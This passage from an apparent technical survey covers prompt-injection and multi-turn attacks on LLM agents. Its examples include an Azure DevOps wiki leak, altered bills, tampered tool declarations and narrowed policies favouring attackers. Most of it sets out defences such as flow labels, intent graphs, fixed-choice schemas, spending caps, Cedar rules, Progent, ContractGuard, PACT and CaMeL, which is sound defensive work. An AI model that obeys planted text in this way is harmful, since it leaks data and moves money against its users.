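On average, the eight agents made the harmful call in 80.0% of cases at the first request and 91.2% by the third, when seven exceeded 90%. The exception was Mistral's Magistral Small, at 77.8%. Its failures were mostly due to lack of ability, since it refused in only about 3% of cases.

Chaining explains only part of the success rate. In 390 of the cases, the researchers also requested the harmful step directly, without the earlier conversation. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method, so the agents would already do most of these things when a user asked. The results are also less certain because GPT-4.1 both designed the chains and judged whether they had succeeded, and the researchers leave human validation for later.

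The defences, all of them instructions added to the agent's prompt, helped much less after repeated requests than at the first. These are the attack success rates for GPT-4.1:

| Defence | First request | By the third request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List of failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarize the user's overall intent first | 79.3% | 87.0% |
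| Weigh harms and benefits first | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Guidelines distilled from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Spotlighting was unlikely to work here, because the harmful request comes from the user and not from outside text. The summary and the weighing of harms both rightly tell the model to consider the whole conversation, but the attacker could usually rephrase the request until the model accepted it. The guidelines worked best, but they came from attacks in the same simulated settings, so they will probably work less well in new ones. Surprisingly, telling the attacker the exact wording of the defence lowered the attacker's success by 7 to 10 points, because it began to argue openly with the defence, which gave the agent something to refuse.

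These rates are probably close to a worst case, because the attacker knew everything in the simulated environment. Li and colleagues also ran 32 tasks with real MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker knew only the tools' schemas. The rate for GPT-4.1 was 35.5%, or 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain.

Li and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 but kept the same models, the newest of which date from mid-2025. There is less evidence on later models, and it concerns planted text. Shavit ran GPT-5.2 on ten AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each, and it followed the planted text in none of the 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. The attack also used a standard public wording that a model's maker could train against. Manifold's chain worked on two agents in July 2026, so attackers who write their own text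 can still succeed.

### What a session check has to remember

Software would need a record of the whole session to stop the Azure DevOps leak. For every item the agent has read, it would have to store what the item is, who wrote it and who may read it. Suppose Leo, the contributor, and Mira, the reviewer, share one project, while Mira and her colleague Ola share the confidential one.

| The agent reads | Written by | May be read by | Anything the agent writes next may go to |
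|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request | Leo | Leo, Mira | Leo, Mira |
| The wiki page | Ola | Mira, Ola | Mira |

Security engineers call such records information-flow labels. If R(x) is the set of people who may read item x, and the model has read x₁ to xₙ, then the software allows a message to an audience A only if

A ⊆ R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ).

The audience for a comment on the pull request is Leo and Mira. The software would let the agent post the comment after reading the pull request, but would refuse the same call after the agent had read the wiki page. The software does not need to inspect the comment's text, so the attacker gains nothing by having the agent translate or encode the page.

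The software has to be this strict because a model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a sentence. As a result, labels only get tighter as a session goes on. Once Mira has the agent compare Leo's change with a confidential design document, she can't have it comment on the pull request in that session, even to say that a variable has the wrong name. She could start a new session for the comment, or approve the release herself.

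The author column supports a different rule. After the agent has read Leo's text, the software could block any consequential action that Mira didn't ask for, such as the pipeline run. To apply this rule, the software has to determine what she asked for, and checking where each argument came from addresses that question one call at a time.

Surapani and colleagues record delegation and provenance in two separate graphs. The delegation graph establishes what the agent may do, and the provenance graph establishes whether the content that led to a call is allowed to trigger it. A tool such as Azure DevOps belongs in both, because an agent needs permission to use it and also receives text written by strangers through it. Most access systems keep only something like the delegation graph, which shows nothing wrong with Mira's agent.

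MCP's existing annotations describe a tool rather than the data it handles. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was adding them to the hosted Azure DevOps server to mark tools as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. They help a developer decide which tools to restrict, but the comment tool has the same annotation whether it posts an honest review or a stolen page.

The application that runs the agent is the natural place to keep the record, because each server receives only its own calls and has no session to link them. If the agent keeps notes, the record must last longer than the conversation. Otherwise, the agent could save the wiki page in one session and post it in the next. Above all, the application needs every service to report who may read each item, but web pages and local files often come without that information.

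### Rules about order

A simpler approach records only which calls have run and blocks certain sequences. The Hacker News advises administrators to search their logs for cross-project pipeline runs, wiki reads and comments that an agent made during a review. Software could check for the same patterns before a call runs, for example by refusing a comment once the agent has opened a page from another project. Shavit summarizes AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules users write in a small special-purpose language.

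An opinion piece in SC Media proposes splitting each write into a draft and a commit, with the commit tool checking the session's state instead of the model's reasoning, on the grounds that an attacker can confuse the model but not the state. This check blocks a commit that has no proper draft, but a hijacked agent that drafts and then commits leaves the same state as an uncompromised one. The rule therefore also needs a person's approval, which the piece suggests as an option, or some link between the draft and the user's request.

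Rules of this kind run quickly and people can read them, but somebody has to think of each harmful sequence in advance. Few people would write a rule against compressing a file, deleting the original and then deleting ZIP files. Reader labels would also miss that sequence, since no data reaches anyone new. A rule about the result, such as never deleting the last copy of a document, would catch it, but only if the software knew that the ZIP file was a copy.

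### Intent graphs

Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, turns this around by listing what the task needs and questioning everything else. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes an intent graph, a plan with three kinds of information:

- steps, each with the tools that it may use
- conditions on arguments, where the request determines them, such as a named recipient
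- links between steps, where one can't begin until another has finished

Ordinary code then compares every call with the graph. It blocks a tool that is missing from the plan or that the agent uses too early, and flags a call whose arguments break a condition. The plan takes a few seconds to write, but each check takes about six microseconds. Planted text can't add a step, because the plan is complete before the agent reads any. In one test task, a user asked for a summary of an event and a list of who was invited. Text in the calendar entry told the agent to send an email, and the code blocked the call because the plan contained only lookups.

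Shavit tested the audit on records of old AgentDojo runs, using 76 tasks not used in its design. The attack column counts runs in which the audit would have missed the first malicious call that wrote something or communicated externally.

| Checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
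| Tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with reads of the user's own data exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The paper's main result, a fall from 45.7% to 3.3%, is for the full audit under a stricter count, which requires the audit to catch the first malicious call even if that call is only a lookup. Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. The links between steps add little protection and block many ordinary tasks, because agents often take sensible steps in an order that differs from the plan.

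The exemption for reads appears harmless in this table, but it would probably have let the Azure DevOps leak through. If Mira asks for a review with comments, the plan will include posting a comment on that pull request. The wiki read would be exempt because it looks up data she is allowed to see, and the comment would go to the right pull request, with text that no condition restricts. The audit would probably stop the pipeline run but miss the leak. Without the exemption, the audit should block the wiki read, provided that the plan does not list the wiki tool. Shavit warns that an attack could escape through a tool that he had classed as a harmless read. The Azure DevOps chain also shows that a harmless read becomes harmful when the plan already contains a write that the attacker can see.

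To recover some of the blocked tasks, Shavit sends flagged calls to a second model. This model receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls but no tool results, so it can't tell where an argument came from. In the version that checks tools and arguments and exempts reads, the second model released 7 of 28 flagged ordinary calls and none of the 226 harmful ones.

AgentDojo's own tool filter takes less compute and does nearly as well. A model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, which let 6.5% of attacks through on the same tasks and did not reduce benign task success. Shavit does not claim that the audit beats the filter, partly because the two were tested differently. The filter ran with a live agent, while the audit only judged recorded runs, which assumes that an agent gives up after a refusal instead of finding another way. He also did not test attackers who knew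 about the audit.

An intent graph also uses the user's request to define what is allowed, so it offers no protection when the attacker makes the requests, as in STAC. Shavit's own results support this, since the audit did no better than chance at detecting simulated sessions in which another person had taken over the account.

### Limits on accumulated effects

A session can also do harm through the combined effect of many calls, even when none of them breaks a rule about order or audience. Surapani and colleagues draw seven requirements for agent authorization from 89 sources, and they conclude that existing mechanisms most clearly fail to meet the requirement to limit this combined effect.

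Deciding what to count is difficult. Money and database rows are easy to total, but the Azure DevOps attacker wanted a single page, which no reasonable limit on volume would have blocked. Deciding how long to count is also difficult. The limit on calls to Ana's database held an attacker to 1,000 of her 50,000 customers per session, but an attacker who plants text in 50 tickets, each of which starts a new session, can reach the whole table without exceeding the limit. A counter for each employee would catch that sooner, but it would also stop an employee with a lot of legitimate work, and an attacker could spread the calls over several employees' agents. If the agents copy what they read into email or shared files, the software has to carry the count across services that keep separate records, often at different companies.

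## Replacing free text in tool parameters with fixed choices

A developer can replace free text with fixed choices in each tool separately, which is simpler than keeping a record of the whole session. In most of the attacks so far, the model could write any text of the right form into an authority-bearing argument, such as a recipient, a web address or a file path. If the model has to choose from a short list, planted text can at most make it choose the wrong item.

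### A toolset before and after

Suppose Ana has an agent that does office work for her online shop, and its first version has four tools. The listing shows only their arguments, all of which are required.

```json
{
  "send_email": {
    "recipient": { "type": "string", "format": "email" },
    "subject": { "type": "string" },
    "body": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "send_money": {
    "account": { "type": "string" },
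    "amount": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "fetch_page": {
    "url": { "type": "string", "format": "uri" }
  },
  "read_file": {
    "path": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

Customer 1042 has now opened a ticket about a parcel that went back to the depot. The agent has to check the parcel's status, pay the courier a redelivery fee and reply to the customer. Ana's redesigned tools for this ticket look like this:

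```json
{
  "reply_in_thread": {
    "thread_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["thr_5521"] },
    "body": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 2000 }
  },
  "pay_registered_payee": {
    "payee_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["packaging", "courier", "web_host"] },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000 }
  },
  "read_source": {
    "source_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["courier_status", "vat_rates"] }
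  },
  "read_document": {
    "document_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["delivery_terms", "order_88310"] }
  }
}
```

The servers behind the tools store the customer's address, bank accounts, web addresses and file locations, and the model handles only their identifiers.

| Change | What the attacker can no longer choose | What the attacker can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient` to `thread_id` | Any address outside the thread | A false or revealing reply to the customer, who may be the attacker |
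| `account` to `payee_id` | Any account that Ana has not registered | A payment to the wrong registered payee, or a wrong amount up to 50 euros |
| `url` to `source_id` | Any other host, path or query | A visit to either of two known pages |
| `path` to `document_id` | `.env`, other folders and symbolic links | The reading of a listed document that the reply doesn't need |

The reply tool is safe only if the server takes the address from the customer's account. The sender of an email can set its reply address and copy other people in, so a server that replied to everyone in the thread would let an attacker add a recipient with a single message. The tool also can't email anyone who has no thread, so an agent that sends Dana the minutes would need a second tool that chooses from Ana's contacts.

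Registered payees solve the problem of the altered bill. The agent reads the bill, recognizes the supplier and picks its `payee_id`. The server then pays the account that Ana registered, so the account number on the bill has no effect. The attacker would next try to change the register, for example with an email announcing that the courier has changed banks. The agent should therefore have no tool that edits the register, and Ana should confirm such changes by calling a number she already has.

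If the agent can choose between only two sources, a fetch reveals at most one bit to whoever runs the pages. But the agent can't browse, so a research assistant would still need the address checks for fetch tools.

A sound containment check still lets a caller reach `.env`, because the file lies inside the project folder. The document tool prevents this because `.env` has no identifier. The server must look up each identifier in a table. If it appended the identifier to a folder name instead, a caller could send `../` again.

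### What a spending cap guarantees

Suppose Ana's payment server also accepts at most 20 payments a day. However completely an attacker controls the agent, the loss in one day is at most

20 × 50 euros = 1,000 euros,

and all of it goes to the packaging supplier, the courier or the web host. An attacker who is none of these gains nothing directly, and Ana knows whom to ask for the money. This bound doesn't depend on the model or on the wording of the attack.

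Ana needs both the register and the cap, because a cap of 50 euros alone would have let through the $3 licence in Zscaler's report and the $45 running shoes in Unit 42's. The register alone would allow a very large payment to the courier.

The bound holds only if the server counts correctly:

- If the count resets at midnight, the agent can make 20 payments just before and 20 just after, for 2,000 euros within minutes. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.
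- If each agent has its own counter, five agents can spend 5,000 euros a day. The counter should belong to the account that pays.
- If two requests arrive together and both find the counter at 19, both may pass. The server has to check and raise the counter in one step.

The loss also grows until someone notices, reaching 7,000 euros in a week. If the agent normally spends about 400 euros a month, a monthly limit of 600 would keep the loss well below that.

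A schema can state the 50-euro limit but not the limit of 20 payments, because a validator checks one call at a time. The common mistakes listed in *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business AWS, include treating rate limits only as a way to control costs. This mistake can let a hijacked agent make calls in bulk for long enough to do damage before anyone steps in.

### Where the list comes from

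The strictest option is a pinned destination, a recipient or address that the developer fixes in the tool's code or settings. The tool has no argument for it, so the model can't choose it. Ana could add `notify_owner(body)`, which always sends to her own address. Pinning suits alerts, logs and reports.

A static enum is a single list of allowed values that the developer writes into the schema for all users and tasks. It works for a few stable choices, such as the page of VAT rates, but badly for ticket threads. If Ana's shop has 300 open tickets and the enum lists them all, one may belong to the attacker, and planted text could make the agent send customer 1042's order details to that ticket.

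Trusted code, meaning an ordinary program that planted text can't influence, can instead build the enum for one user or one task. When customer 1042 opens a ticket, the program finds the ticket's thread, order and parcel in the shop's database and writes those identifiers into the schemas. The attacker's thread is then not in the list, and an enum with one value pins the destination for the whole task.

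For this to be safe, the program has to build the list from records that outsiders can't write, and finish it before the agent reads any outside text. An intent graph such as Shavit's also sets its limits early, but a language model writes it and can misinterpret the request, a risk that a database lookup avoids. The lookup is less flexible, because if the customer asks about a second order, the agent has to stop until the program or a person adds that order to the list.

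### How long a list can be

Providers limit the size of schemas in strict mode. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values per schema, counted across all arguments. If one argument has more than 250 text values, those values may total at most 15,000 characters. All the names and values in a schema together may total at most 120,000 characters.

A list of 1,000 values can therefore average at most 15 characters per value. Only 681 payees would fit if the list used 22-character bank account numbers, but all 1,000 would fit with short identifiers such as `payee_0417`.

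Anthropic publishes no maximum number of values in a list of fixed choices, so developers can find the longest workable list only by trying. It limits a request to 20 strict tools, 24 optional arguments and 16 arguments that accept more than one type. It also limits the size of the grammar compiled from the schemas and stops compiling after 180 seconds. A user on Google's developer forum reported in the thread *Error with too many enums in structured output* that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a list of 3 options but rejected one of about 100. This is one person's experience with an older model, not an official limit.

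Lists for a single task rarely reach these sizes, but they have other drawbacks. Anthropic has to compile each new schema, which delays the first request that uses it. It then stores the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, without the protection it gives patient data in messages, so a clinic must not put patients' names in an enum.

Ana's 50,000 customers would exceed OpenAI's limit in any case. For a list that long, the schema can declare a plain string and the server can look up the value. The schema then accepts any string an attacker supplies, but the server still refuses every identifier outside its list.

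### Why the server repeats the check

The server should do that lookup even when the schema contains the full list, partly because strict mode has gaps. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees arguments that match the schema, but the company's fuller guide lists exceptions. Strict mode doesn't support numeric ranges or text lengths, so it wouldn't enforce the 50-euro maximum or the 2,000-character limit in Ana's schemas. A raw request containing such limits gets an error. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove the limits and mention them in the argument's description instead, and only some check the answer afterwards. Claude may also return a listed value with different capitalization, without any error.

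OpenAI enforces numeric ranges, except for fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on their own data. A developer who switches provider or model could lose a payment limit without changing the schema.

Other reasons have nothing to do with the provider. Strict mode is optional, and a server may receive calls from an application that doesn't use it, or from code that the agent wrote and ran. Ana may remove a payee while a session is still using the old list. Above all, `thr_5521` is a real thread in everyone's session, so the server has to know which user and task the call belongs to and compare the identifier with its own copy of that task's list. Surapani and colleagues support this with the classical security principle of complete mediation, under which software checks every attempt at the point of use instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

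AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends strict schemas with enums at the model, validation in the tool's own code, and rules at a gateway between the two. It warns against validating user input while trusting the arguments the model produces. The schemas mainly reduce failed calls, and an attacker who gets around them still faces the other two layers.

### A Cedar rule in full

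The third layer uses a policy language, in which people write rules that software evaluates on every call. AWS offers Amazon's policy language, Cedar, in AgentCore, a service for running agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between agents and their tools. AWS argues that such rules are easier to audit and that a company can change them without redeploying its tools.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. This one, modelled on an AWS example about refunds, covers Ana's payments:

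```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_registered_payee",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-central-1:123456789012:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "office-agent" &&
  ["packaging", "courier", "web_host"].contains(context.input.payee_id) &&
  context.input.amount_cents >= 1 &&
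  context.input.amount_cents <= 5000
};
```

The first part names a logged-in caller, one tool and one gateway. The conditions require the caller to be the office agent, the payee to be one of the three, and the amount to be between one cent and 50 euros. Without the lower limit, a negative amount would be allowed, and a poorly written payment system might treat it as a withdrawal. AWS explains that Cedar refuses any call that no `permit` rule matches, and that a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Ana could therefore suspend all payments by adding one `forbid` rule, without changing the other rules.

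A rule of this kind evaluates one call at a time, so it can't count to 20. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds conditions on the time of day, which could limit payments to office hours. AWS also has temporal rules, which match earlier events in the session. In one example, a transfer's destination account must have appeared in the result of a balance lookup within the past hour. That rule would block a transfer to an account number the agent had seen only in an email, but planted text could still make the agent choose the wrong one of the accounts it had looked up.

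People make mistakes in such rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds must be "$500 or less" but enforces this with the condition `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error only blocks a permitted refund, but the opposite error would allow amounts that the company meant to forbid. AWS can also translate a rule from plain English into Cedar, but warns that the English has to be unambiguous. Whether a rule is written by hand or translated, a developer should test calls just below, at and just above each limit.

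### Rules that change during the task

Cedar rules stay the same until someone edits them, but the rules in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can change during a task. A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a comparison, a list or a text pattern. It also sets whether, after a refusal, the software ends the run, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent tries something else. As in Cedar, `forbid` rules come first and the software blocks any call that no rule matches. Progent builds its rules on JSON Schema, so the language that describes a tool's arguments for everyone can also restrict them for one task.

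In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows `send_email`, so the software blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

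The model that updates the policy reads outside text, so an attacker may fool it too. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas, makes this comparison exactly. The software applies a narrowing at once and holds an expansion for approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

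The guarantee is limited because a narrower policy can still favour the attacker. Suppose the current policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker has altered the record that gives the user's Slack name. The model then narrows the rule to the attacker's name. The solver accepts this because the old policy already permitted messages to the attacker, but the new policy forbids messages to the real user. The remedy is to start with a tight policy, for example by having trusted code fill in the user's own Slack name before the agent reads anything.

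*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make errors when they write Progent rules by hand, and that updates based on hostile tool results may loosen the limits. The solver's protection against the second problem depends on the approver, and a developer can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

### How fixed choices fail

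A fixed choice may allow more than the developer intended. `courier_status` is safe because it leads to one complete address. A developer who finds that too restrictive may list host names instead, but if one of those hosts lets outsiders open accounts, an attacker can again direct uploads to their own account, as Rehberger did. Similarly, if Ana registers a payment company such as PayPal as a payee and the tool has a field for the final recipient, the agent can pay anyone with a PayPal account.

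Entries can also stay on the list after the reason for them is gone. If a supplier closes and a stranger buys its lapsed domain, `courier_status` leads to the stranger's page. Ana's payees are listed in the schema, the server's register and the Cedar rule, so if she deletes a supplier only from the schema, the other two layers still accept it. It would be better to generate all three lists from one register and give each entry a review date, as AWS recommends for the tools themselves.

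Attackers can easily create some identifiers. Anyone can get a valid thread by opening a ticket, and many companies let suppliers register themselves through a web form. Checking that such an identifier exists therefore proves very little. The names the model sees beside the identifiers also matter, because the model may choose an attacker registered as "Courier (new account)" over the real courier.

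Content arguments remain free text. The `body` of a reply can contain another customer's details, a link to a fake login page or a promise Ana never made. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks on text output or attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as steering an agent towards one of several valid products. Ana can reduce the danger by giving the agent only the documents of the customer it is answering and by having the server strip links from replies. She could also replace the body with a choice of templates, which would work for delivery notices but not for complaints that need a real answer.

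The most common failure may be that people loosen the limits. The genuine bill for 98.70 euros in the AgentDojo-style example would exceed Ana's cap. After a few such refusals, people might raise the cap to 100 euros, which would double the worst daily loss to 2,000 euros. A separate rule for that supplier, allowing one payment of up to 100 euros a month, would let the bill through and add only 100 euros to the possible monthly loss. Before widening a list, somebody should find out why the software refused the calls. AWS suggests an alarm on rising validation failures, because they can come from a badly configured tool or from an attack in progress. A team that treats them all as a nuisance may permit the attacker's value.

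### When someone alters the declarations

All these limits rely on declarations, so an attacker who can change a declaration doesn't need to persuade the agent. In MCP, the server supplies each tool's schema. In AgentCore, AWS uses the gateway's list of tools to generate the structure that Cedar rules can refer to. Suppose someone adds an argument `account_override` to the payment tool, and the payment system acts on it. Ana's rule would still permit the call, since none of its conditions checks the new argument.

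*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) studies this risk in a gate that hides dangerous tools from the agent. The gate relies on a contract for each tool, which declares what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. The gate shows the agent a high-risk tool only if the task requires that tool and the authorization is in place. The study used a simulated registry of 100 tools, eight of them high-risk, and an agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could.

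The gate showed the agent each of the eight high-risk tools when the attacker falsely declared in the tool's contract that it could run immediately and would complete the task in one step. Changing only the risk label succeeded at most 25% of the time, because the gate first discards any tool that the task doesn't seem to need. A defender with little time should therefore check each tool's declared behavior before its risk rating.

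Their defence, ContractGuard, has three parts:

1. It rejects contracts that a trusted party has not signed.
2. It compares each contract's fields with a signed reference copy and restores any that differ.
3. After a tool runs, it discards any result that the contract did not declare.

Iyer and Babu tried every combination of changes in their model, 256 for each high-risk tool. The attacker still succeeded with seven of the eight tools against the first two parts of the defense together. The eighth was a transfer tool that the task could legitimately authorize, so attacking it gave the attacker nothing extra. No combination worked against all three parts. The search also found a flaw in an earlier version of the defense, which an attacker could get past by keeping a trusted signature and deleting the authorization requirement. Six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, showed the same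 pattern in a smaller test.

The result covers only the changes the researchers modelled, and it depends on the signed reference. If an attacker replaces the reference, ContractGuard will restore every contract to the attacker's version. The third part acts after the tool has run, so it can keep a false result from unlocking further tools but can't reverse a payment or recall an email. The benchmark did not measure the delay and engineering work that signing would add.

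Ana could apply the second part to her own tools by keeping a signed copy of the schemas and having the gateway refuse any tool whose declaration differs. That would catch `account_override`. The register of payees would need the same protection, since changing it alters where money goes without touching a schema. If both protections failed, the limit of 1,000 euros a day would still hold, as long as the payment server reads it from its own settings and not from the tool's declaration.

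## Checking each argument against the user's request and its source

A fixed list of permitted values works when a developer can name them before the agent starts. Many tasks need a value that nobody knows in advance, such as the account number on a new supplier's bill or an address in an old email. Software can still check such a value when the agent makes the call, by tracing where it came from and comparing it with the user's request. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 do this separately for each argument.

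### A web page may fill the body but not the recipient

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the page evil.com and email the summary to boss@company.com. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use this example to argue against judging a tool call as a whole. The task requires the page to supply the email's body, but the page should not influence who receives it. Their system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles, and the role determines how trusted the source of its value must be.

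| Role | Examples | Least trusted source that PACT accepts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, web addresses, file paths, accounts | The user |
| Command | Shell commands, queries that change data | The user or trusted code, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Passwords, keys, tokens | Trusted code |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, reports | Anything, including a web page |
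| Selector | Identifiers, search filters | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Flags such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

The sources form an order:

EXTERNAL < TOOL_OUTPUT < USER < TRUSTED

EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails, files and outside services. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools, USER covers what the user typed, and TRUSTED covers constants that the surrounding software supplies.

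Every value v carries a tag ⟨O, τ, B⟩, where O is the set of sources that contributed to it, τ is its trust level, and B is the set of obligations that a trusted procedure still has to clear. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

Mixing can therefore add sources and lower trust, but never the reverse. Before a call runs, PACT checks three conditions on each argument:

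1. The value's trust is at least the minimum for that argument.
2. None of its sources is on the argument's list of forbidden sources.
3. A trusted procedure has cleared all obligations.

If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

In the benign version of the example, the recipient has the tag ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩. The body combines the user's request with the page, so its sources are {user, web page} and its trust is min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL. In the hijacked version, the recipient also comes from text on the page.

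| Argument | Minimum trust | Honest call | Hijacked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `recipient` | USER | USER, passes | EXTERNAL, fails |
| `body` | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL, passes | EXTERNAL, passes |
| Decision | | Allow | Block |

Fan and colleagues use the same pair of calls to prove that a monitor with one label per tool must misjudge at least one of them. Such a monitor either requires the same minimum trust level for every argument of `send_email` or has no minimum. The least trusted argument in both calls is EXTERNAL, so the monitor blocks the honest email if the minimum is higher than EXTERNAL and allows the hijacked one otherwise.

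In a controlled test with correct tags, PACT completed 8.3% of ordinary tasks when it treated each tool as a single unit and 100% when each argument had a role. It blocked every attack in both setups.

The list of forbidden sources lets PACT refuse a value from one of those sources even after it has passed through an intermediate tool. An agent might have a tool reformat text from a web page and then use the result in a deployment command. The reformatted text counts as TOOL_OUTPUT, but the web page is still among its sources, so PACT can refuse it. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps, the share of attacks that PACT blocked in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%.

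PACT alone cannot resolve the case of the altered bill, because the genuine account number and the thief's both fall below the minimum trust level for a target. At its most precise setting, PACT lets a trusted procedure certify a value for one role. Certification can raise the value's trust only to a fixed level, and PACT keeps the record of its sources. For Ana's shop, that procedure could look up the number in her register of payees.

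### How software learns where a value came from

These checks are simple to compute once the tags are right, but an ordinary log does not contain the tags. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log may show an agent opening a web page and later sending an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

PACT has to reconstruct each argument's source. It looks first for an exact match with something the user typed, then for an exact match with a field in an earlier tool result, and then for a recognizable transformation of either. If the source is still unclear, PACT assigns low trust to authority-bearing arguments and consults a language model for the others. On 20 real MCP tools, this procedure identified the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct source 77.4% of the time.

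Random labelling errors do less harm than consistent ones. In another controlled test, Fan and colleagues randomly mislabelled half of all roles, and PACT still blocked 88% of attacks and completed 72% of ordinary tasks. When they labelled every target as content, PACT blocked only 40% of attacks. The worst error in practice is trusting a tool's output too much, because no later step corrects it.

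On AgentDojo, with automatic labelling, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks on three of the five models tested, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% for the same models undefended. It stopped all the attacks, but only one to three of the 27 had succeeded against the undefended models, so this result is weak evidence of security. For the other two models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another, a difference of one attack.

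Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for a week on 280 calls across 15 tools, after 75 minutes of setting up the roles. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 ordinary calls. These results are encouraging for ordinary use, but with only 13 attacks, the true blocking rate could be as low as about 77%.

A simpler approach is to label each piece of text with its source and rely on the model to follow the labels. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests this on 450 controlled tasks with open models. Changing only the label, from trusted to untrusted, changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases where the text suggested a competing answer, so labels do have some effect. But unauthorized text could still mislead the models. In 2.4% of comparisons where a piece of valid evidence was removed, the model went wrong with the unauthorized text present and was right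 again without that text. No attacker had tuned the text, so the rate could be higher in a real attack.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, records sources as the agent works instead of reconstructing them afterwards. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

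For the user who wants to send Dana the minutes and says that her address is in last week's mail, the plan might be:

```python
mail = search_mail("Dana")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Extract Dana's address", mail)
minutes = read_document("minutes")
send_email(address, "Minutes of this morning's meeting", minutes)
```

As with Shavit's intent graph, the plan is complete before the system opens the mailbox, so an attacker's message can only change the value of `address`. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before `send_email` runs, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

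That policy determines what happens to the false Dana. Both addresses came from the mailbox, so a rule that checks only sources must accept both or refuse both. The record of readers could distinguish them if the minutes carry a list of permitted readers that includes Dana's real address.

Fan and colleagues class CaMeL with the systems that judge a whole call at once. But Nikolaou and colleagues describe a CaMeL policy as receiving each argument with its own records, so it could apply different rules to the recipient and the body. The theorem about single labels would then not apply. CaMeL refused six of nine legitimate calls in Fan and colleagues' small diagnostic test, but they tested their own implementation, and its policies may have been stricter than necessary.

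Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that in the original AgentDojo test with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% with no defence, and used almost three times as much text. With the weaker models in Fan and colleagues' test, it completed only 11.3% to 30.9% of ordinary tasks. Weaker models may fail more often to write a working plan, so the reduction may shrink as models improve.

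CaMeL also checks a call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It would detect that the recipient comes from the quarantined model, describe the problem to the privileged model and prompt it for a repaired plan. This avoids running a plan that will fail at its last step, but the check cannot use values that the agent has not yet read.

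### Which tool may supply which value

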